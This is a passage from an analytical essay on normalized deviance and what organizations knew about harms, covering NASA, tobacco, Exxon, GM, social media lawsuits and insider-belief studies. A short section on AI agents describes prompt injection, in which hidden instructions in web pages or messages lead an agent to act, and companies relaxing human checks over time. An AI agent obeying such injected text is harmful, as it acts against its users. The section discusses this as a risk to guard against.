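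A second accident is weak evidence for her theory. Columbia was lost on the 113th shuttle flight. If the risk had been a constant one in 100 per flight, there was a 59% chance of losing at least one shuttle in the 88 flights after Challenger. The board's findings about how the accident happened are better evidence, because bad luck wouldn't explain why managers had again treated repeated damage as reassuring. But the findings are not independent of her theory. Aerossurance notes that Vaughan first testified to the board as an expert witness and then worked as a researcher on its chapters about the organization.

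### Drift without a shared belief

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured people at work as moving within a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company goes bankrupt; beyond the second, staff have more work than they can manage; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, so over time working practices move toward the accident boundary. People notice approaching bankruptcy or exhaustion, but they often can't see the accident boundary until they have crossed it.

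Rasmussen argued that safeguards can make this boundary harder to see, because when a system has several, people can let one lapse without any visible effect. Suppose the heater company's buyers switch to a cheaper valve because the factory inspects every batch. The factory then shortens its inspections because it assumes the buyers insist on a good valve. Each department saves money, each relies on a safeguard that the other has weakened, and nothing goes wrong until a bad batch arrives. Nobody has to persuade anyone that the danger is acceptable, so Rasmussen's explanation requires less than Vaughan's, which depends on a group developing a shared belief.

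In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an army officer turned organizational scholar, described what he called practical drift. In April 1994 two American fighter planes shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Orders required the fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered, but the helicopter crews routinely went in first. They also stayed on a radio frequency that the fighters weren't using inside the zone. Each unit had adapted the written procedures to suit its own work. Snook argued that this was harmless until the units had to act together, when each assumed that the others were still following the procedures as written.

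At NASA, people followed procedures that allowed the standard to slip, while in Iraq the written standard stayed the same and practice moved away from it. An auditor checking compliance, which is what companies usually pay for, might have caught the helicopter crews but would have found nothing wrong with the booster group. An auditor would have caught the booster group by comparing each year's accepted damage with the original design.

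### Whether the managers had a choice

Many readers have objected that this account excuses managers. Allinson, a philosopher, complains that Vaughan turns responsible professionals into cogs in a machine. He asks how the launch can be a routine mistake when engineers who knew the seals well opposed it and four managers overruled them.

He is right that the night was not routine, but he seems to be wrong that the engineers were unanimous. Drawing on interviews with all 34 participants, Vaughan counts fifteen working engineers on the call, seven of whom opposed the launch. The commission called only those seven to testify, so the public never heard from engineers who supported it. The engineers who objected had also helped write the earlier analyses that found the O-rings acceptable. Still, most people would want a very good reason to launch after nearly half the engineers had objected.

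Allinson's argument about the burden of proof is harder to answer. Before every earlier launch, engineers had to show that it was safe to fly. On January 27 they had to show that it was unsafe, which they could hardly do for a temperature at which no shuttle had flown. Vaughan acknowledged in her book that the burden had shifted, and explained that this was because Thiokol had changed its position. But if the managers demanded more proof of danger than of safety, they were doing what motivated disbelievers do. In the managers' favor, NASA did often stop for technical reasons. The engineers who opposed this launch had earlier obtained a two-month delay, and NASA had already postponed Challenger three times. The managers may have applied the same demanding standard to everyone, and that standard may have been unsuited to a new kind of worry.

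Other critics think the account plays down power. Charles Perrow, the sociologist who argued that some complex technologies are bound to have "normal accidents," did not regard Challenger as one of them. He thought culture was the wrong explanation when people with authority had overridden people with knowledge. Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, argues more broadly that when people talk about "safety culture," they place responsibility on the lowest-ranking workers and ignore inequalities of power and conflicts of interest.

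Vaughan replies that the standard story instead hides power, because it blames a few middle managers. In her view, political leaders and top NASA officials "set up the tragedy" years earlier, when they promised cheap and routine space flight, contracted out the work and let civilians fly to promote the agency. Those decisions shaped what seemed reasonable to an engineer in 1986. She told Times Higher Education in 1996 that outside pressures "trickle down" through an organization in subtle ways.

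This answers Silbey better than it answers Allinson. Vaughan adds that the top officials meant no harm either and saw their decisions as normal. Yet Allinson quotes her book as reporting that they purposely weakened the internal safety system. They also cut testing, and in 1984 they ignored their own advisory panel's warning that the shuttle wasn't ready for regular operation. People who reduce safety checks after an expert warning may not intend harm, but their conduct is closer to recklessness than to drift. The astronauts were never told about the O-ring problem. The booster engineers may have drifted while the people who set their budget took a risk they had been warned about.

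When Vaughan sent Boisjoly her draft, he raised a different objection: "You make us sound like puppets." He had opposed the launch as strongly as he could and felt her theory did not allow for that. Vaughan still holds people responsible. But if history and culture made the decision as nearly inevitable as her book sometimes suggests, it is hard to explain why Boisjoly argued against it when he had the same training and history as his colleagues.

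The theory may also be too broad to identify harmful drift by itself. Vaughan suggests that the normalization of deviance may help to explain failing marriages, child abuse in foster homes and the decline of Victorian attitudes to sex, and that it is part of all change. Engineers who relax a limit because experience has shown it was too strict also treat former deviance as normal, and they may be right. One way to tell this from harmful drift is to ask whether the engineers can say in advance what result would make them tighten the limit again. NASA's engineers apparently had no such result in mind, since they found a way to accept each new kind of damage.

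### Companies and AI agents

People who worry about AI products have since taken up the idea. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discusses an essay with the same title by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger is concerned with AI agents, language models that can take actions such as sending email or running code. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them. This is called prompt injection, and nobody can rely on a model to resist it every time.

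Rehberger argues that companies let agents act on text they can't trust. Usually nothing bad happens. Over time they relax their precautions or stop having a person check the agent's actions, because "it worked last time." They mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Willison had been wondering whether anyone would take the problem seriously before an attack did major economic damage.

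Rehberger's comparison with NASA is only an analogy. He hasn't followed one company's decisions over time, as Vaughan did, and without such a record an outsider can't tell drift from calculation. A company that removes human checks may have stopped noticing the risk, or it may have decided that speed matters more than its customers' possible losses. The comparison also makes the companies look too careful, because NASA's engineers analyzed each piece of damage before accepting it, while the people Rehberger describes skip the analysis.

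Attackers make the problem worse because they can wait until companies have given their agents more access and reduced the checks on them. By comparison, the chance of cold weather didn't depend on how much NASA trusted its O-rings. A year without a successful attack is therefore even weaker evidence that an agent is safe than 24 successful flights were that the shuttle was safe.

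## What company records show: tobacco, oil, ignition switches and social media

Vaughan could follow NASA's reasoning because a presidential commission had made the agency hand over its papers. Lawsuits have similarly opened the files of several industries. Claims that a company knew about a harm usually rely on these files, and the strongest evidence is often a memo in which a company scientist described the danger years before the company admitted it.

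Such a memo shows what its author thought. The people who decided to keep selling may never have received it, or may have read it and disagreed. So each case requires finding out who held the information, whether it reached the people who decided, what they did to get more of it or to avoid it, and what they told outsiders. Their public statements are usually the least helpful evidence, and their decisions about which studies to pay for and which to stop are often more useful.

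### How lawsuits distort the evidence

Everyone who reads these files knows the outcome, which can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to predict than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias by having people read an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the result, and their estimates were still too high.

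In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested hindsight bias in a setting closer to a trial. They asked one group whether a city should pay an operator to watch a bridge in case of floods, and 24% said it should. A second group, acting as jurors, read that the city hadn't paid for an operator and that a flood had followed, and 57% found the city negligent. Warning jurors about hindsight bias and asking them to resist it made no real difference.

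Lawyers add to the problem without doing anything improper, because their job is to find the most damaging documents. Suppose a company's staff write 1,000 comments on a product. If the product is safe, each comment has a 1% chance of sounding alarming, because some people worry more than others and some tests go wrong. If it is dangerous, the chance is 3%. The company would then expect about 10 alarming comments on a safe product and about 30 on a dangerous one, and the chance of a safe product having none is less than one in 20,000. A jury that saw only the ten worst comments would see much the same thing in both cases.

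The jury would need to know how many comments there were and what the others said. It would also help to know how often the same people had raised alarms that came to nothing. Plaintiffs' lawyers have no reason to collect that information, and a defendant's lawyers can rarely hold anyone's attention with 970 dull memos.

Files can also understate what people knew, since they leave out conversations, shredded papers and whatever a cautious employee decided not to write down. Employees may have discussed a danger at length even if the files contain no warning about it. These gaps don't offset the opposite distortion, which is that a warning in the files was probably less conspicuous at the time than it looks in court.

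### Cigarettes

On January 4, 1954, most of the large American cigarette makers ran an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in about 400 newspapers. The press had just reported an experiment in which cigarette tar caused tumors on the skin of mice. The companies replied that nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not harmful to health. They promised to pay for research and called the public's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business."

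Tobacco executives may have believed some of what they told the public. R. J. Reynolds did have a 1953 survey in which its chemist Claude Teague concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. But the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which met the industry's leaders that December, recorded in a private planning memo that the leaders were strongly convinced the charges had no sound scientific basis. The firm had less reason to flatter its clients in a private memo than in an advertisement. The large studies that followed smokers over several years hadn't yet reported, and some respected scientists were unpersuaded. Motivated disbelief is a reasonable description of the executives in January 1954, because they badly wanted the mouse experiment to be wrong and there was still enough doubt for them to think it was.

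The doubt shrank quickly inside the industry. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories and reported that, with one exception, the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963, six months before the Surgeon General's report on smoking and cancer, Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote to colleagues that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. The document can't be dismissed as hindsight because it records a senior executive's own conclusion at the time, so the reader doesn't have to guess whether a warning reached a decision-maker or whether he took it seriously.

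The United States sued the cigarette manufacturers for fraud in 1999. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in her 2006 *Final Opinion* that they had deceived the public for half a century about disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes and their marketing to young people. The advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, in its summary *U.S. District Judge Gladys Kessler's Final Opinion*, quotes her description of an industry that "survives, and profits, from selling a highly addictive product." On appeal, a higher court upheld her findings in part, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. The main finding of fraud survived the appeal.

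Kessler also described an understanding among the companies that none of them would do experiments on smoking and disease in its own American laboratories. Reynolds closed its animal laboratory in 1970 and dismissed the scientists. Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany and took care to keep its reports out of American files. Philip Morris was still getting answers, so it was avoiding a paper record that a court could order it to produce, rather than being willfully blind to the results. Justice Kennedy's suggestion that a person who avoids confirmation may already know fits these companies better than it fits DuPont, which refused to pay for a study at all.

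The tobacco companies' files therefore support knowing indifference from about 1960, at least among the scientists, lawyers and executives who wrote to one another about the risks. They contain less evidence about individuals in later decades. In 1994 seven chief executives told a congressional committee under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Prosecutors investigated them for perjury but never charged any of them. It is hard to convict someone for misstating a belief, and the companies had been repeating their denials for forty years, so one or two of the seven may have come to believe them.

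### Exxon's forecasts

Exxon's files show that the company sought out unwelcome information about climate change. In 1977 a company scientist, James Black, told its top management committee that burning fossil fuels was probably warming the planet. Exxon then fitted an oil tanker with instruments to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea, hired climate modelers and let them publish. In 1982 a manager circulated a primer on the greenhouse effect widely among Exxon's management, with an instruction not to share it outside the company. Whatever went wrong later, senior people received the information and funded more research for several years. Exxon cut back much of the work in the 1980s, when oil prices were falling.

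The best-known study of these files looks at how good the forecasts were. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), collected every available temperature projection that the company's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003 and compared them with what happened. They judged that between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method. On average, the scientists had predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, which was in line with academic and government forecasts of the period. The study also gave each forecast a skill score:

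skill = 1 − |forecast warming − actual warming| ÷ actual warming

A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a forecast of no warming scores zero. If the world warms by 0.18°C per decade and the forecast was 0.20°C, the score is 89%. The company's forecasts averaged 72%.

Exxon's public statements were very different. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. In 2000, after merging with Mobil, the company ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science." In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran accused ExxonMobil of exaggerating uncertainties and of "feigning ignorance" about whether and when anyone could measure human-caused warming.

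The study shows that the company's statements contradicted its own scientists' forecasts. The skill scores can't establish whether anyone was feigning doubt, because in 1982 nobody could tell a forecast that would later score 90% from one that would score 20%. An executive who read the primer knew that his scientists expected substantial warming, but he also read about large uncertainties and couldn't know that the scientists would turn out to be right. The study partly meets this objection by showing that independent scientists were making similar forecasts, so an executive who doubted his own staff also had to doubt most of the field.

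In the mid-1990s, engineers on a gas project off Nova Scotia, whose owners included Mobil, Shell and Exxon's Canadian subsidiary, allowed for half a meter of sea-level rise due to global warming. Somebody there may have believed in the danger, but raising the platform may also have been an inexpensive precaution, worth taking even if the engineers saw only a 20% chance of needing the extra height. The people writing the advertisements were not the engineers and may have believed something different.

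ExxonMobil says the claim that "Exxon knew" is wrong, and that its critics have presented well-meant internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. It points to a 2019 ruling in which New York judge Barry Ostrager cleared it of defrauding investors and praised the conduct of its staff. But that case concerned how the company had accounted for future climate regulation, and Ostrager wrote that he was not absolving ExxonMobil of responsibility for climate change.

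Willful blindness doesn't fit the years when Exxon was paying for research, and nothing suggests that its scientists had grown used to the danger. It is harder to tell whether the executives of the 1990s showed knowing indifference or motivated disbelief. Raymond had a doctorate in chemical engineering and could certainly have understood the forecasts. He demanded a great deal of proof from climate models but accepted a short run of satellite readings that seemed to show cooling. A motivated disbeliever would do that, but someone who knew better could have picked the same readings to persuade an audience. The public files don't include private remarks that might settle the question, as Yeaman's memo settled it for Brown & Williamson.

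### General Motors' ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars, mostly small Chevrolets and Saturns, whose ignition could slip out of the "run" position if a heavy key ring pulled on the key or the driver's knee bumped it. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars for the fault. At the time it counted at least 13 deaths, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124.

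GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out what had taken so long. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*, his inquiry covered more than 350 interviews and 41 million documents. His 2014 report consists largely of examples of structural secrecy. The engineer in charge of the switch approved it in 2002 although it took much less force to turn than GM's specification required. Other engineers heard about stalling cars in 2004 and 2005, but they classed the fault as a matter of customer convenience, not safety, because a driver could still steer and brake. They didn't realize that switching off the ignition also switched off the airbags. GM considered several fixes and dropped them because it found no acceptable business case for any of them. It told dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings.

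People outside that group worked out what it had missed. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash connected the position of the ignition with the airbags' failure, and his report sat in GM's files. Meanwhile, GM's own investigators were puzzled that the airbags failed in older cars but not in newer ones. The engineer had approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the part number, so the records did not show that the part had changed. An expert working for a dead driver's family eventually discovered the change by taking the switches apart.

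The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* quotes Valukas's conclusion that "Group after group and committee after committee" failed to act or acted too slowly. He blamed ignorance and bureaucracy and found no deliberate cover-up. Insurance Journal (2014) describes a safety team that tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot. It also reports Valukas's finding that GM's top officials, including chief executive Mary Barra, knew few details of the defect. Employees told him about the "GM nod," in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. Some said they didn't take notes at safety meetings because they thought the lawyers wouldn't like it, though he found no evidence that any lawyer had told them so.

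On this account, GM's case is the closest to the drift that Vaughan and Snook described. The engineers who treated stalling as a convenience problem passed that label on to the next committee, which had little reason to reopen the question. But there is less sign that a standard loosened year by year. GM made its mistake about the airbags early, and because the work was divided, no one corrected it.

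The warnings were also harder to notice at the time than they seem now. By GM's original count, the switch killed one person for every 200,000 cars over about a decade. Someone reading crash reports then would have had to pick those cases out from all the ordinary crashes involving 2.6 million cars. Valukas's team had far more to search, but they knew what they were looking for.

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thinks this account is much too kind. In a letter to Valukas, it accused him of building "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and leaving out evidence that GM's top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect (Center for Auto Safety, 2014). In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the group adds that he ignored 2,004 death and injury claims on the recalled cars that GM itself had reported to the regulator, and that he interviewed nobody about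 the 2001 decision to choose the weaker switch over a safer one. Many of those claims must have had other causes, so the total doesn't show how many people the switch hurt. The group's point about the 2001 decision is stronger, because knowingly choosing a cheaper, weaker switch would look much more like calculation.

Valukas's position is also a reason for caution, because GM was paying him, his law firm had long worked for the company, and prosecutors were already investigating. Lawyers suing a company look for people who knew, but a company facing criminal charges would much prefer a finding of incompetence. In the 2014 *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, he told a Senate committee that GM had asked him to explain why the recall took so long, which is a narrower question than who knew.

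His conclusion looks weakest for the last two years. In 2015 GM paid $900 million and admitted to federal prosecutors that some of its staff knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, but that it didn't tell its regulator about the defect until early 2014. The lawyers are the hardest to classify. Outside counsel had warned them that juries might punish GM over the airbags, but they kept settling cases one at a time. Perhaps they thought the engineers were dealing with the problem. If they suspected otherwise and chose not to ask, they were willfully blind.

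### Social media on trial

Thousands of lawsuits in the United States accuse Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), YouTube, TikTok and Snap of designing their products to addict children. In November 2025, Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) allowed one of them to go to a jury. The plaintiff, K.G.M., a California woman who was 20 at the time of the verdict, said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11 and developed depression and anxiety. Judge Carolyn Kuhl said Meta could argue that the content K.G.M. saw had caused her injuries, but found evidence that Instagram's features had drawn her into compulsive use.

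The main outcomes by early November 2026 differ in how much they decided about the companies' knowledge.

| Date in 2026 | Outcome | What it decided about knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| March | New Mexico jury penalizes Meta $375 million | Meta misled the public and took unfair advantage of children |
| March | Los Angeles jury awards K.G.M. $6 million from Meta and YouTube | Both knew or should have known of the danger, and both deserved punishment |
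| August | New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567 million | Little: the platforms are a public nuisance because of what they do to teenagers |
| August | Meta settles with nearly every state for up to $18 billion | Nothing |
| October and November | The companies settle with two more teenagers | Nothing |

Duffy (2026), in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, a CNN report on K.G.M.'s case, wrote that the jury had found that the companies "knew their design was dangerous." Jurors answered a broader question. On Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), they had to decide whether Meta knew or should "reasonably have known" that Instagram was dangerous to minors, so they could say yes if they thought Meta had simply been careless. The YouTube form had the same wording.

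The jurors went further when they awarded punitive damages against the companies, which California allows only with clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Even the mildest of these requires conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety, which is close to recklessness. The award is therefore better evidence of the executives' state of mind than the answer that made the headlines. Still, the jurors had spent weeks in court with the young woman who was hurt, and Kamin and Rachlinski's results suggest that this would have made the danger look more obvious than it was.

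The New Mexico verdict against Meta is similarly hard to interpret. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, the jury counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law, at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each. The law covers false statements that a company makes "knowingly," but the state's highest court has interpreted this to include statements that the company would have found to be false with reasonable diligence. Attorney General Raúl Torrez went further. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) quotes his claim that Meta's executives "knew their products harmed children" and lied about it.

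Two of the jurors who spoke to the Albuquerque Journal described something in between. Lindsay Payton didn't think Meta was out to do evil, but she said that its people "are aware of what's going on and they know the extent of it," which fits the definition of knowing indifference. Molly Archuleta thought Meta had proved that it cared about children, and said the jury had struggled over whether the company had willfully let harm happen. The final vote was 10 to 2.

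The most quoted internal documents are mostly about growth, so they don't settle whether Meta's executives believed Instagram was harming children. KIOS's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $3 million* (2026) describes what K.G.M.'s lawyers showed the jury, including the line "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another memo, 11-year-olds returned to Instagram at four times the rate they returned to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. These documents are strong evidence that Meta knew it had underage users and valued them, but an executive could have written either one while believing that Instagram was good for children.

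A brief by lawyers suing Meta, made public in November 2025, describes a 2020 company study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the brief, Meta dropped the project and internally attributed the result to bad publicity about the company, while some of its researchers privately defended the finding. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. The objection has some merit, since people who know they have deactivated Facebook may well expect to feel better. It would be more convincing if Meta had run a better study afterwards or had been as critical of research with favorable results.

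A 2023 lawsuit by Massachusetts makes a similar allegation about Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. His staff, worried about girls' body image, had proposed banning filters that imitate plastic surgery. The suit says he refused, citing users' demand for the filters and a lack of data showing harm. If that account is right, the warning reached the person who made the decision, and his response suggests that he wanted proof of harm before banning the filters but not proof of safety before allowing them. This fits motivated disbelief, although someone who simply didn't want to give up the filters could have offered the same reason.

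Zuckerberg gave a more general defense at K.G.M.'s trial, asking why people would keep using a product if it gave them a bad experience. This argument holds only if people can easily stop, and the plaintiffs say teenagers use the apps compulsively. If so, heavy use is not evidence that they enjoy them. Cigarette makers could have made the same argument about smokers. If Meta's managers really treat time spent on Instagram as a sign that it is good for people, any increase in use will reassure them, even one that comes from compulsion. Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026) quotes a related point from Judge Bryan Biedscheid's August ruling. He called the platforms a nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement," even where that is bad for teenagers.

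The companies deny nearly all of the allegations. Meta told reporters after the August ruling that it was confident in its record of protecting teenagers and that the claims against it "misrepresent the facts." Google says YouTube is a streaming service, not a social media site. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the award to K.G.M., and Meta appealed in July.

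They also have a better scientific argument than the tobacco companies had by the 1960s. Researchers still disagree about how much social media contributes to depression in teenagers, and most studies that only compare heavy and light users find small average effects. An executive could have read that research fairly and concluded that the apps do little harm to most children. That would not excuse ignoring the minority whom the apps may harm badly, or the sexual predators at the center of the New Mexico case, whose existence nobody disputes. The record so far supports motivated disbelief about mental health and something closer to recklessness about predators. It doesn't rule out that senior people at Meta privately accepted the worst findings.

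Settlements have made it harder to find out what social media executives believed. Meta's deal with the states ended a federal trial before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Novak Jones (2026), in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, reports that Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, was also due to testify when his company settled at the start of November. The next test trials are to begin in March 2027, and until then most of what the public knows about these executives' beliefs will come from documents their opponents selected.

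## Statistical tests of whether insiders believed their own story

Economists and accounting researchers have tried to infer executives' beliefs without relying on documents picked by lawyers. Some have studied what insiders did with their own money, when they had nobody to persuade. Others have studied how a deception began, since a planned lie should leave a different trail in a company's accounts than a hopeful estimate that managers later had to defend.

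A purchase puts a rough limit on what the buyer can have believed. Suppose a trader considering a holiday home in 2005 expects to gain 8% if house prices hold up and lose 30% if they crash. As an investment, the house makes sense only if he thinks the chance of a crash is below 8 ÷ (8 + 30), or 21%. If he would also enjoy the house, and values that at 5% of the price, the limit rises to 34%. If he buys, he may be worried, but he can hardly be convinced that a crash is coming. Any one buyer may have private reasons, such as a new baby, so the method needs many buyers and a comparison group.

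### Mortgage managers and their own houses

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used this method on the people who turned American mortgages into securities before the financial crisis. Their employers pooled home loans and sold investors claims on the payments. Later lawsuits turned up emails in which some people handling these products called them garbage, and many readers concluded that Wall Street had known a crash was coming. Most of the emails came from middle managers and traders, not chief executives, so the researchers studied middle managers.

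The researchers drew 400 people, mostly vice presidents and managing directors at banks, lenders and investment firms, from the registration list for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They used public records to find which homes each person had bought and sold. They did the same for two comparison groups. One was 400 stock analysts who worked for similar firms and also did well in the boom but didn't cover homebuilders. The other was 400 lawyers outside real estate, matched to the mortgage managers by age and location.

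Managers who foresaw a crash should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least stopped buying more. In their main test, the researchers counted purchases of second homes and moves to a more expensive house. They left out first homes because people often buy those for family reasons.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
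| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The mortgage managers bought more than the analysts in all three years and sold less. The gap in purchases in 2005, adjusted for age and for who already owned several homes, was nearly seven per 100 homeowners, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap with the lawyers was smaller and could be due to chance.

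The mortgage managers' trading also cost them money. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's returns from 2000 to 2010 with what that person would have earned by keeping the homes they owned at the start. By this measure, the mortgage managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Those who sold mortgage securities did 6 points worse than those who bought them, though the public most suspects the sellers of having known about the bubble. The managers bought more homes than the analysts, and the gap was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York.

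The records don't support the objection that the managers were spending their bonuses and expected their lenders to bear any losses. The managers typically borrowed about 80% of the price, as everybody else did, and they didn't favor states where a lender can't pursue a borrower's other assets. Their purchases weren't noticeably smaller relative to their incomes, though the income data are poor. Once the crisis came, they sold their 2004–2006 purchases sooner than the others did, mostly after losing their jobs, which suggests that they hadn't expected the good years to end.

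### What the house purchases leave open

The results rule out the idea that the typical manager thought a national crash was likely and close, but some managers may have thought so. If 40 of the 400 had been sure of a crash in 2005 and had bought nothing, the other 360 would have needed to buy at a rate of only 13.4 per 100 to produce the average of 12.1.

The managers could have known that they were selling bad loans without foreseeing a crash. A trader might have seen that a borrower had lied about his income and still have thought that rising prices would let the borrower refinance or sell. Credit Slips' *Why Housing?* (2012) blames the bubble on middlemen who exploited what investors couldn't see in these securities for their own short-term gain. The managers' house purchases are compatible with that explanation, because they suggest that the managers were wrong about house prices but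 are weak evidence of whether they were honest about the loans.

It is also unclear why the mortgage managers were wrong. An early draft by Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did, so some well-informed outsiders may have read the market better. That would fit Bénabou's account of colleagues who keep one another hopeful. But the published paper does not rule out that someone who weighed all the available information fairly would still have missed the bubble.

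Willful blindness is hard to test with home purchases. Someone who strongly suspected a crash and avoided confirming it should have been reluctant to buy a second home, so the purchases are some evidence against willful blindness. But a manager who stopped asking questions when he was only slightly uneasy would still have bought the house, and so would a manager who had asked every question and reached the wrong answer.

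### Optimism that managers later had to defend

Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, studied 49 companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, accused between 1996 and 2003 of misstating their accounts. They classified 13 of the cases as frauds. In those 13, the SEC described personal gain as the main motive and made at least one executive hand money back. According to their summary, the 13 include some of the most notorious scandals of the period, among them Enron, Tyco, Adelphia and HealthSouth.

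In the other 36 cases, managers mostly wanted to meet a budget or Wall Street's forecasts. Schrand and Zechman think these cases began with optimism. A manager may have made a hopeful estimate in good faith, or knowingly exaggerated a little because he expected next year's profits to cover it.

Either way, a bad second year leaves him in trouble. Suppose a company's true sales are stuck at $100 million a year. Its managers expect growth, so they count $5 million of next year's sales early and report $105 million. If sales don't grow, they have only $95 million left to report the next year, so they need to count $10 million early to report $105 million again. The year after that, they need to count $15 million early. Otherwise they have to announce a fall and explain it.

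The real misstatements grew more slowly. At the median company among the 36, the amount rose by 18% in the second year and 26% in the third. To check whether these companies had just been unlucky, Schrand and Zechman compared them with companies of similar size in the same industries that the SEC hadn't accused. Median true earnings fell by 38% in the first year at the misreporting companies and by 31% at the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Because both groups had similarly bad years, the researchers infer that the accused managers had been more optimistic about theirs.

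Hiring is the best sign that the hope was real. In the year before the first misstatement, the median misreporting company increased its staff by 28%, compared with 11% at the matched companies. In the first year of the misstatement, when earnings were already falling, 28% of the misreporting companies cut staff, compared with 40% of the matched companies. A manager who only hoped to avoid getting caught would have had little reason to hire more people. In the frauds, by contrast, true earnings collapsed in the first year and then leveled off, and the executives kept inflating profits even as business improved.

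Schrand and Zechman warn against concluding that three-quarters of the companies were honest. By the time the SEC acted, they write, the misstatements in all 49 cases were "intentional acts, not errors." Optimism may explain the first year, but a manager who counts sales early for a third year knows that the accounts are false.

The line between the two groups also depends on motive and on what the SEC thought it could prove, not on what anyone believed. A manager who invents sales is lying whether he does it to protect his division's budget or to sell his shares. Some of the 36 may therefore have been deliberate from the start.

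Schrand and Zechman had less success showing that executives at the 36 companies were unusually overconfident. These executives had smaller bonuses than executives at other companies, which some economic models associate with mild overconfidence, but they didn't differ in education or sex. They had also spent less time at their companies, though the researchers had expected them to have spent more.

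Larger samples gave clearer results. One measure of belief was how long executives held stock options that they could have cashed in. But Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared the usual version of that measure with detailed personality assessments of chief executives and found that it also picks out less able ones. An executive who holds options too long may believe in the company or may just be bad at managing money.

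### Selling shares before the bad news

Other researchers have looked at whether insiders sold their shares before the public learned of a problem, which would suggest that the insiders knew about it. CFA Institute (2016), an association of investment professionals, summarizes research on top managers' share sales at companies with accounting scandals and concludes that these managers were willing to manipulate earnings so that they could sell at inflated prices. The results were strongest at companies that later restated more than four quarters of earnings, and where managers stood to lose most by not selling.

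This seems to contradict the optimism explanation, but the two may apply to different stages of the same case. A manager who sells shares in the third year of a misstatement reveals what he thought that year, but he might have been hopeful in the first.

Data breaches are closer to public harm, since customers may suffer when criminals get their details. In March 2018 the SEC charged a former chief information officer at Equifax with selling shares before the credit bureau announced a breach affecting 148 million people. *Insider Trading Ahead of Cyber Breach Announcements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes how Zhaoxin Lin and three colleagues tried to find out how common this was. They found that share prices fell by an average of 1.44%, after allowing for the wider market, in the five days surrounding each of 258 breach announcements between 2011 and 2016.

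They then counted insiders' sales in the three months before a breach became public, excluding a sale as routine if the insider had sold in the same calendar month for three years. The remaining 807 sales, made by 170 insiders before 192 breaches, saved each insider an average of $35,017 per breach.

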